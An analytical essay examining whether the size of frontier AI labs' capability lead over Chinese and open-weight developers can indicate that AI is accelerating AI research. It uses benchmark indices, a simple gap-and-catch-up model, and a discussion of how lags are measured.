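# Can the size of frontier labs' lead reveal whether AI is accelerating AI research?

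## Background: leading labs, followers and the automation of AI research

Companies that build advanced AI systems increasingly use those systems to build the next ones. At some labs, models already write most of the code, and they also run experiments and prepare training data. If this help makes research faster, the lab with the best models should benefit most and pull further ahead of its competitors. An outsider could then try to estimate the speed-up from the size of the lead. This is appealing because test scores for AI models are public, while most other facts about the research are secret.

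### Who leads and who follows

Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) hold the top places in late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs models on several benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and averages the results into its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's newest model is first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November with about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

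The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, and a follower is any developer whose best model is weaker. The leader changes over time. In December 2025, Google led a ranking maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index on October 27, Anthropic led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI with 57, and Google's best model had 50. Three weeks later, a Google model scored 60. OpenAI and Google currently count as followers too, though very close ones.

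The more distant followers are mostly Chinese. In the October results, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 46, while the best models that Artificial Analysis tested from DeepSeek and Zhipu both scored 32. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is also in this group. Among American companies, Meta has fallen back, and its inexpensive Muse Ember scored 36, the same as the smallest current Claude. Many of these developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while the leaders mainly sell access to models they keep on their own servers.

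Chinese models and open-weight models overlap only in part, though plenty of commentary treats them as the same category. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when the model scored 46 points. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as closed and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open. A lead over Chinese developers can therefore differ from a lead over open-weight models on the same day.

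### What a lab puts into progress

A lab uses staff time, computing power, data and ideas to build better models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the staff's work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas are worth the computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and build datasets.

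AI has contributed first to the engineering side of AI research, much as researchers expected. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers, who all thought that automation over the following five years would concentrate on coding and debugging. Owen found that setting the direction of research takes relatively few hours, but a project depends heavily on it. By mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described Claude as at least as good as skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still far behind them at choosing goals.

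A lab has to divide its computing power, or compute, among several uses. Researchers need some to test ideas, usually at a small scale. The lab needs much more for the training run that produces a finished model, and more again to serve customers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimates that compute is currently tripling each year, so a lab would make progress even if its staff worked exactly as they did in 2023.

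Data now includes much more than text from the internet. Labs also train models on automatically scored practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments. One lab employee told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them, far more than he could have made alone. Ideas are the better algorithms and training methods that get more capability from the same chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. That split is an informed guess, and many calculations depend on it.

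### Automation, researcher uplift and research speed-up

Claims that AI is "accelerating research" can refer to different quantities. The easiest to observe is automation, the share of research work that AI does. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

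One reason is that people use AI for work they would never have done themselves. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years of saved labour would be a mistake, because Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of research staff. Even this has two versions. A serial uplift of three means that AI is as useful as having everyone work three times as fast. A parallel uplift of three means that it is as useful as having three times as many similar people, which Redwood Research considers much less valuable. (Some steps have to wait for others, however many people are available.)

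Estimates of uplift at Anthropic alone vary widely. In March 2026 the company polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Redwood Research guessed 1.55 times, with low confidence. Kwa started from the eightfold rise in code and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. A standard economic model of production then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI code is wordier than human code, which seems likely, the estimate drops to around two. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

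The poll probably deserves the least weight of the three. In an earlier METR trial, which Kwa cites, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. Those developers had less practice and weaker tools, but the result is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

Research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a lab's overall rate of capability progress, with computing power and staff held fixed. It is what matters for the lead. Anthropic's safety policy contains a similar threshold. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it as requiring progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause rather than extra compute or other inputs.

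Research speed-up is usually smaller than researcher uplift, because experiments also take time to run on computers. Suppose a team needs five days to prepare an experiment and interpret the result, and the computers need five more to run it. If AI triples the staff's output, their five days shrink to about 1.7 but the run still takes five, so each experiment takes 6.7 days instead of ten. The team is then 1.5 times as fast, and even infinitely fast staff would only make it twice as fast. These figures assume that computers are available as soon as an experiment is ready. If other teams already keep them full, the extra experiments wait in a queue and the lab completes no more than before.

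Real labs have more room to adapt, since people with time to spare can design better or smaller experiments. Redwood Research allows for this with a formula in which the pace of algorithmic research is multiplied by L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the factor by which staff work faster and C is the factor by which compute for experiments grows. If L triples and C stays fixed, algorithmic research goes 3^0.55, or about 1.83, times as fast. But Redwood estimates that algorithms account for only two-thirds of progress, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 1.83 + 1/3, or about 1.55. Redwood finds staff exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range tripling L speeds up overall progress by a factor of between 1.26 and 1.77.

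Redwood Research's central figures imply that doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa uses the same exponents but gets 3.5, because he stops before the step that sets aside the contribution of larger training runs. Redwood reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about eight. Anthropic has written that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which comes to forty if the observed uplift is the fourfold figure from the poll. Redwood strongly doubts Anthropic's figure, as does anyone who accepts exponents near Redwood's. Given the spread in these estimates, someone who knew a lab's researcher uplift exactly could not yet say what its research speed-up was.

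### What a capabilities index measures

Comparing labs over several years requires a common scale, because individual benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once scores approach 100%. The most developed attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one score, using a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. A statistical procedure estimates all of these numbers together from the available results, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Two models with no benchmark in common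 can still get comparable scores if results from other models link their benchmarks.

A single number for capability makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject.

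The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult benchmarks, going from 145 to 150 should raise a model's score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 48% to 72% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Epoch AI estimates that, when the index was new, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task, in human working time, that models could handle in METR's tests.

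Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, nearly double the earlier pace. At that rate, one point equals about three and a half weeks of progress at the frontier. But individual scores are imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro had the top score in December 2025, 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which spans more than five months of progress at that rate. ECI points also differ from points on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, so one should not be subtracted from the other.

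### Why the lead looks useful, and what to ask of it

Outsiders have little other evidence of how far AI has automated AI research. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of this depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. They think research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company. Giving evaluators deeper access only partly solves the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies to report, but outsiders can't compute most of them on their own.

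Measuring a lead, by contrast, requires only published scores, not access to a company's internal data. Epoch AI found from its own index that GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Anthropic, one of the leading labs, holds that public benchmarks show what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies. If so, the size of a lab's lead on benchmarks can't reveal whether AI is accelerating research. The objection is surely right about a single score, since a high score may come from faster research or simply from more chips. Comparing labs over time might work better, because anything that affects all of them equally cancels out.

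Whether the size of the lead is a better indicator depends on which inference one wants to draw. If the lead grows, AI might be speeding up the leader's research, but the lead could also have grown just as much without any speed-up. If the lead stays the same for a year or two, that might rule out a speed-up, but AI could also be making research much faster while the lead hardly changes.

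## Why a faster leader should pull ahead, and what the argument assumes

The case for reading a speed-up off the lead rests on a feedback loop, in which better models help a lab build its next ones sooner. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. Better models speed up AI research.
2. The leader does its research with better models than the followers have, or with more copies of them.
3. Followers do not get the same speed-up.
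4. Copying does not cancel the difference.
5. Nothing else moved the lead.
6. The scores measure the lead well.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, the lead should grow. Inferring a speed-up from a growing lead also requires premises 5 and 6. A sceptic who infers from a steady lead that there is no speed-up needs them too, because the leader might have sped up while losing some other advantage.

### Better models, and who gets to use them

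The claim that better models speed up research is fairly safe in a mild form, since even the lower estimates of researcher uplift at Anthropic are well above one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, defend a far stronger version. They ask what would happen if AI did all AI research while the stock of computer hardware stayed fixed. Better models would do better research, but discoveries would get harder as the easy ones ran out. To judge which effect is stronger, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which in their model means progress would keep accelerating. They expect limited computing power and months-long training runs to slow the process but not necessarily stop it. The argument from the lead requires only that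 AI speed up the leader's research more than everyone else's.

A leader can benefit more from AI assistance because its models are better, or because it can run more of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mainly emphasizes the number of copies. The essay is mostly about labs with roughly a tenth of the computing power of the frontier companies, and it treats AI assistance as an unpredictable factor. Frontier companies can run more copies of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI assistance "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

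The assumption that the leader has better models to work with is weak among the top labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of each other on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, so each can offer its researchers nearly the same help. If AI speeds up research more at one of these labs than at the others, the difference would have to come from how they use their models or from models they have not released. The assumption is much more plausible when the leader is compared with Chinese and open-weight developers, whose best models score far lower.

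A better model helps the leader pull away only if competitors can't use it too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed that recursive self-improvement could entrench the American lead over China, but Parker Whitfill doubts that a leader could keep competitors from using its models. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, and would have the best model without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. OpenAI could try to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, but Whitfill asks whether anyone has explained how, legally or technically. A likelier plan is for the leader to keep its best models for internal use. That would protect its advantage in research speed, but would make the lead harder to see, because public scores would leave those models out.

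Followers can also narrow the gap by working out what the leader did or by training on its models' outputs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A frontier lab jumps ahead with an advance, such as reasoning models, and other labs then identify it, replicate it and catch up. A lead that has been growing for half a year may be just the start of such a cycle.

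More chips, more money or better staff could also widen a lead, and their effects are easy to mistake for those of AI. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton School, drew a similar inference from how often labs release models. He wrote that even very limited self-improvement should raise the pace, and that this appeared to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the claim by counting major releases since 2023. Over the latest four quarters Anthropic had released six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate. But SwiftAlerts points out that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. Google's burst of releases in the spring of 2026 also doesn't fit well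 with the claim that only two labs are speeding up.

### From a growing lead to a speed-up

Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (roughly, "Why are American models ahead again?"), applies the argument to the United States and China. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, noticed that no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis' ranking in December 2026. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. A year earlier, the gap had at times seemed only a few months, and some people in the industry thought basic models were becoming a commodity.

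Part of the change came from the index, which Artificial Analysis revised in late October to add real software engineering, scientific tasks and more private tests. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version and twelfth on the new one. Qi considers the revision reasonable because the new tasks are closer to the work people now want from models, and that may well be right. But a drop in rank that comes from changing the test is not evidence about how fast any lab's research is going.

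Qi also attributes the American lead to controls on chip exports, American labs' efforts to stop others from training on their models' outputs, and their progress in cutting costs. In Qi's account, recursive self-improvement adds to these ordinary causes. A model is now both the industry's product and a tool for developing the next one, so a lab with a more capable model can also do research faster than its rivals. Stronger American models used to help Chinese labs too, because those labs could train on the outputs. American labs are now restricting that training while using their models more heavily in their own work. Qi thinks less capability may be spreading to Chinese labs just as the feedback within American labs gets stronger.

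Qi concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to say a structural gap in research speed has formed, let alone that the United States will stay ahead for good. This caution is justified, because chip controls and limits on distillation, both on Qi's list of causes, would widen the lead even if AI had no effect on research.

*RSI递归自进化* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a stronger version of the argument, in which the first company to get recursive self-improvement working will leave the others behind permanently. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports a similar prediction about the United States and China. It says the prediction seems reasonable, but adds that Chinese developers are also interested in self-improvement and start from a different theory of how intelligence works.

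A Huxiu article objects that capability follows an S-curve, in which progress levels off until somebody finds a new principle, and that more computing power doesn't bring that breakthrough any closer. Followers would have time to narrow the gap during such a plateau, however good the leader's automated researchers were. The article adds that information travels more slowly in organizations of more than about 150 people, so a small, capable team might outpace a large company.

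### From a small lead to no speed-up

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), argued that the close race between AI companies was evidence against a rapid take-off. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that people who feared a rapid take-off had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, the leading models were clustering around similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other, "which shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power for the same reason. The economist Tyler Cowen, who put the post on his blog, agreed that GPT-5 gave no support to the more extreme scenarios.

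Sacks concludes only that there had been no rapid take-off, by which he means one leader pulling far ahead of everyone else. Close competition is decent evidence that this had not happened by August 2025, though he wrote that the situation could change. Concluding that AI was not speeding up research at all would require assuming that the followers weren't receiving the same help as the leader. By Sacks's account the top models were about equally good, so five American companies could all have been speeding up together.

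Other writers are puzzled that the lead isn't larger. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects puts the lag of open models at a steady six months or so, although many people would have expected it to grow because the top American labs can spend much more on research. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noticed that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since the autumn of 2025, even though the American labs had more computing power and better models to help with the research.

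The analyst offers several explanations. Catching up may be easier than going first, Chinese labs may be learning from American models' outputs, and comparing only the two fastest Chinese labs makes China's progress look faster. The index may also favour skills that are easy to train for. All of these could be true even if AI were making American research much faster. scaling01 also found no sign on the ECI that Chinese models were on course to catch up.

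### A simple model of the gap

The model here is only an illustration of how a speed-up and catching up combine. It uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

A leader gains *a* points a year on a capability index. A follower gains *b* points a year by its own efforts, and it also closes a share *k* of the gap per year by learning or copying from the leader. If *G* is the gap in points, then

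dG/dt = a − b − kG.

The difference between the labs' own rates of progress widens the gap, and copying narrows it. A wider gap leaves the follower more to copy, so copying has a stronger effect as the gap grows, until the two effects balance. Setting dG/dt to zero gives a steady gap of (a − b)/k points. The leader gains *a* points a year, so the steady lag, the time since the leader passed the follower's present score, is 12(a − b)/(ka) months.

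In the base case, a = 15, b = 9 and k = 1, so the steady gap is 6 points and the steady lag is 4.8 months. With a catch-up rate of 1, if both labs stopped making progress of their own, copying would remove half of the gap in about eight months and 63% in a year.

These values are close to what analysts have measured. The frontier rose fifteen points a year on the ECI up to December 2025. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated scores of 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 161 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and put Kimi K3 about five months behind the American frontier.

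The 9 points are a guess, and a chart would not show them. At the steady gap, the follower gains 9 points a year by itself and 6 from catching up, matching the leader's 15. scaling01 reports that Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and Zhipu 16.2, against 14.3 for OpenAI. These similar totals do not show that the labs are equally good at research. Anthropic has gained faster, at 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview.

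| Case | a | b | k | Steady gap (points) | Steady lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 15 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Leader doubles its rate | 30 | 9 | 1 | 21 | 8.4 |
| Both labs double their own rates | 30 | 18 | 1 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Leader doubles, catch-up rate doubles | 30 | 9 | 2 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| No speed-up, catch-up rate halves | 15 | 9 | 0.5 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Leader doubles, catch-up rate halves | 30 | 9 | 0.5 | 42 | 16.8 |

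If the leader alone speeds up, its lead grows, as the argument predicts. The gap rises from 6 points to 21, and the lag from 4.8 months to 8.4.

If both labs double their research rates, however, the lag doesn't change. The steady lag equals 12(1 − b/a)/k, which contains the labs' rates only as a ratio. A leader ends up 6.6 months ahead if it doubles its rate while the follower speeds up by half, or if it speeds up by a third while the follower's rate stays the same. Because the lag depends on how much more the leader has sped up than the follower, it doesn't indicate how much either has sped up.

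When both labs double their own rates, the lead doubles from 6 points to 12 but stays the same in months. Two analysts using the same scores could therefore disagree about whether the lead had grown.

The lag also can't exceed 12/k months, which makes it a poor gauge of very large speed-ups. With a catch-up rate of 1, even an infinitely fast leader would settle only a year ahead. A leader that sped up tenfold would end up 141 points ahead, but the lag would be only 11.3 months, compared with 8.4 months for a leader that doubled its rate.

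A change in the catch-up rate can affect the lead as much as a speed-up by the leader can. AI that helps a leader invent new methods may also help a follower reconstruct them. If the catch-up rate doubles along with the leader's own rate, the lag falls to 4.2 months, slightly below where it started. If nobody speeds up but the leader gets better at guarding its ideas and its models' outputs, the catch-up rate might halve. The lag would then double to 9.6 months, which is longer than if only the leader's rate had doubled. If the leader's rate doubled and the catch-up rate halved, which is roughly the situation Qi fears, the lag would be 16.8 months.

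### How long a speed-up takes to show

Even when only the leader speeds up, the lag takes a while to grow. If the leader doubles its rate overnight from the base case, the lag first falls, from 4.8 months to about 4.5 after three months. It is back at 4.8 after six months and reaches 6.2 after twelve, still well below the eventual 8.4.

The lag falls at first because the follower is matching scores that the leader reached some months ago, when the leader was still gaining 15 points a year. The wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so it now covers that stretch slightly faster than the leader did. The lag starts to rise only after a little over four months, when the follower reaches scores that the leader set after speeding up.

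The gap in points starts growing immediately, from 6 to 9.3 after three months, 11.9 after six and 15.5 after twelve. But a three-point rise would be hard to detect, because the uncertainty range for a single top model on the ECI has spanned about seven points. The delay also weakens Sacks's argument. If one company had begun to pull away in the spring of 2025, its lead in time over the others might have looked no longer than usual in August.

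### When the gap does not settle

The speed-ups so far have been single steps. With recursive self-improvement they would grow as the models improved, and the idea of an irreversible lead depends on this. Suppose that every extra point of capability adds *g* points a year to a lab's own rate of progress, for leader and follower alike, and let *c* be the difference between the labs from all other sources. The equation becomes

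dG/dt = c − (k − g)G.

As long as the feedback *g* is weaker than the catch-up rate *k*, the gap still settles at c/(k − g). With c = 3 and k = 1, it settles at 3 points without feedback, at 6 if g is 0.5, and at 30 if g is 0.9. If g is above 1, the gap grows faster and faster. So a lab can be improving itself recursively without its lead growing indefinitely, if competitors copy it quickly enough. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* makes a comparable distinction for economic competition, between temporary technological leads and conditions in which a lead widens over time. It warns that people who mistake one for the other will either overreact to a temporary lead or underestimate a lasting one.

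A runaway gap in points can still open up while the lag shrinks. If g is 1.1, a leader that starts 6 points ahead and gaining 15 points a year is 9.8 points ahead one year later. But by then it is gaining 45 points a year, so it passed the follower's current score only three months earlier.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with a similar outcome. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In early 2026 it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI, "and more importantly, faster than their competitors". The scenario assumes that algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so overall progress would be about 25% faster. By mid-2026 the leading Chinese company is about six months behind, and China is losing ground on algorithms because its models are weaker.

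In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the trained parameters of OpenBrain's newest model in February 2027. By August, AI speeds up algorithmic progress 25-fold in America and 10-fold in China, and China's lag has shrunk to two months. AI 2027 projects that the lag will then grow, because China has lost its last spy and faces new restrictions on chips.

In *AI 2027*, the lag shrinks from six months to two while research accelerates enormously, so someone who watched only the lag would miss the acceleration. OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June and 25 in August, so two months at those speeds are worth between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so it isn't evidence about how real leads behave, but it forecasts huge speed-ups without a long lag.

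### One lead, three unknowns

To work backwards from a measured lead, an outsider has to estimate *a*, *b* and *k*. The leader's rate, *a*, is the easiest because it shows up in published scores, at least if the lab releases its best models. The other two are much harder to separate. With *a* = 15, a steady gap of 6 points fits *b* = 9 and *k* = 1, *b* = 12 and *k* = 0.5, or *b* = 3 and *k* = 2 equally well. A follower with *b* = 12 is nearly as productive as the leader and learns little from it, while a follower with *b* = 3 depends mostly on the leader's ideas. Both would post the same scores as long as the lead stayed steady.

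Measuring the lead in both points and months doesn't help with this, because dividing one by the other only gives the leader's rate again. Even if we knew that the leader's rate had doubled, we would still have to find out whether the lab had gained more from its AI models or bought more chips.

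## What counts as a lead, and how it is measured

The equations above treat each lab's capability as a smooth line. In practice, labs release a model every few weeks or months, and testers can only estimate how good each one is. An analyst can calculate a lead from these releases and uncertain scores in several defensible ways, which give quite different results.

### The gap, the lag and two directions in time

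Let L(t) be the highest score of any model that the leader has released by date t, and let F(t) be the same for the follower. The gap in points is L(t) − F(t). The lag is the number of months from s to t, where s is the first date on which the leader had released a model that scored at least F(t). Analysts often treat a whole group as the leader, such as all American labs or all developers of closed models. L(t) then comes from whichever member of the group has the highest score at date t.

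The lag in months and the gap in points can look very different on the same day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each record-setting open-weight model with closed models on the Intelligence Index. On June 17, 2026, the best open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, with 51 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that was the lag. But Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, so the gap was nine points. The lag would have been the same if Fable 5 had scored 80 or had never come out, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached 51.

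This is the backward-looking lag, the time since the leader had what the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has now, which nobody could know in June. A month later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57, still three points below Fable 5.

The two lags are equal only if leader and follower progress at the same rate. In the base case above, the gap is 6 points and the backward-looking lag is 4.8 months. If the follower gained only 10 points a year in total, it would need 7.2 months to make up those 6 points. If the leader suddenly speeds up, the forward-looking lag lengthens at once, while the backward-looking lag takes several months to respond. The forward-looking lag would therefore be more useful for detecting a speed-up, but it requires a forecast. scaling01 notes that this is why people usually mean the backward-looking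 one.

scaling01's own figures for Kimi K3 include both. On the ECI the model fell between GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5. Counting from the model just above gives a lag of 4.4 months, and counting from the model just below gives 5.3. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models gives 6.1. Looking forward, the Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model. Moonshot's own, steeper trend would get there in 8.6 months.

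These forward-looking figures count from Anthropic's announcement in April, so a figure of eleven months means that, as of mid-July, China would need just under eight more months. Both figures are reasonable, but they are easy to confuse.

### How Epoch AI arrived at four months

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the backward-looking lag of open-weight models for Epoch AI. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the open model with the highest ECI score so far and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

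Calculating the lag for each day matters because the lag grows between releases. Until the follower releases a better model, its best score stays the same, so the lag increases by one day every day. A new model then reduces it suddenly. yaroslavvb measured the lag only on days when a new open model set a record, which is when the lag is at a low point. That is probably one reason why yaroslavvb's recent figures, roughly two to three and a half months, are lower than Epoch AI's.

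Edwards and Emberson then used a method called bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the scores. They drew benchmark results at random from the full dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, to form a new dataset in which some results appeared twice and others not at all. They recalculated every model's ECI score from this new dataset. Repeating the process many times gives a spread of plausible scores for each model.

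They compared models within each of these samples, which removes some of the luck that the models share. For instance, a sample that happened to contain more of the results that favor recent models could raise both models' scores. An open model counted as having caught up with a former leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The lag on a given day was the time since the lead was last held by a model that the open model had caught up with.

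For example, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 151.6 points, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. That put it between GPT-5, at 150, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, at 153.5. By these central estimates, Kimi K2.6 matched the frontier of mid-November, five months earlier. But its range is so wide that in one sample out of twenty it might well score above Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps also above GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December, which had 154.2. If it scored above both but below the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on February 5, its lag on April 20 was only two and a half months.

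The lag averaged four months across all the days. The gap in points is the difference between the best closed and best open scores on each day, so measuring it required no matching rule. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Edwards and Emberson also tried a stricter definition of "caught up", under which the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the older model's. This increased the measured lag by half, to six months, even though the models and scores were the same.

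The stricter figure is probably better for tracking a lead over time, because uncertainty shortens the lag under the 5% rule. If a model has few benchmark results, its score varies a lot between samples, so it beats more recent leaders in 5% of them. If testers later fill in the missing results, the lag can grow even though no lab has become faster. The stricter rule avoids this bias, though any single central estimate may still be several points off.

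An earlier Epoch AI study, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change to four months as a slight widening, but this compares five months of 2026 with an average over almost three years. The points are also not quite comparable, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in, while keeping GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's older model o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the October data and less than three points below it in the May data, although neither model had changed.

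### Release dates and hidden models

A single launch can remove most of a lead. In mid-June the best open-weight model was nine points behind on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released major models between 8 and 16 July. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 and came third, which cut the open-weight gap to three points within a month. It is hard to believe that Moonshot's research sped up enough in four weeks to explain the change.

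Such jumps can widen or narrow the lead, which is largest just after the leader releases a model and smallest just after the follower does. Averaging the lead over several months removes most of this fluctuation, but newspaper stories about a new model nearly always report the lead at one of these extremes.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as a release. In its October 2026 results, Artificial Analysis put the gap between open and closed models at 12 points, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although its weights were still unpublished. The gap was 26 points if only models that people could already download are counted.

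Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that public scores also understate the lead when leading labs hold back their best models, which they may do for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The choice of starting date can change the measured lead by months, as it does for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to a model of that name from February 24, 2026, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the finished version. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same ECI score, on June 9. scaling01's trend line suggests that Chinese models will reach that level in March 2027. The lead would then be about twelve months counted from staff access, eleven from the announcement and nine from the release of Fable 5.

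Delays in releasing models weaken the argument from the lead mainly when the length of the delay changes. If the leader always released its models two months late, the measured lag would always be about two months too short, but any growth in it would still show. scaling01 suspects that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because they were unsure of the legal situation, and that this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up. If labs began to reserve their most useful models for their own research, the public lead could shrink just as AI started to speed up that research. Outsiders can rarely check whether labs are holding models back, although METR's evaluators have seen some internal scores at Anthropic.

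Testing before release has a similar effect. scaling01 thinks American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, which could hide another month or so of the lead.

### Ceilings, floors and familiar tests

The gap between two models' scores shrinks as they approach a benchmark's ceiling of 100%. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, the ECI's formula predicts scores of 50% and 73% for models with capabilities of 145 and 150. It predicts 98% and 99% for models with capabilities of 165 and 170, which are also 5 points apart. A plain average of such scores would make a leader's advantage seem to have almost vanished.

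Testers replace tests that have become too easy for the best models. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests from its index, including the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. The next two models scored 49 and 48, so harder tests don't always show a large lead. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the best models had saturated it.

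The ECI handles ceilings better because its formula already accounts for the way scores level off near the maximum. But once scores on nearly every benchmark are close to 100%, even the ECI has little information for comparing models.

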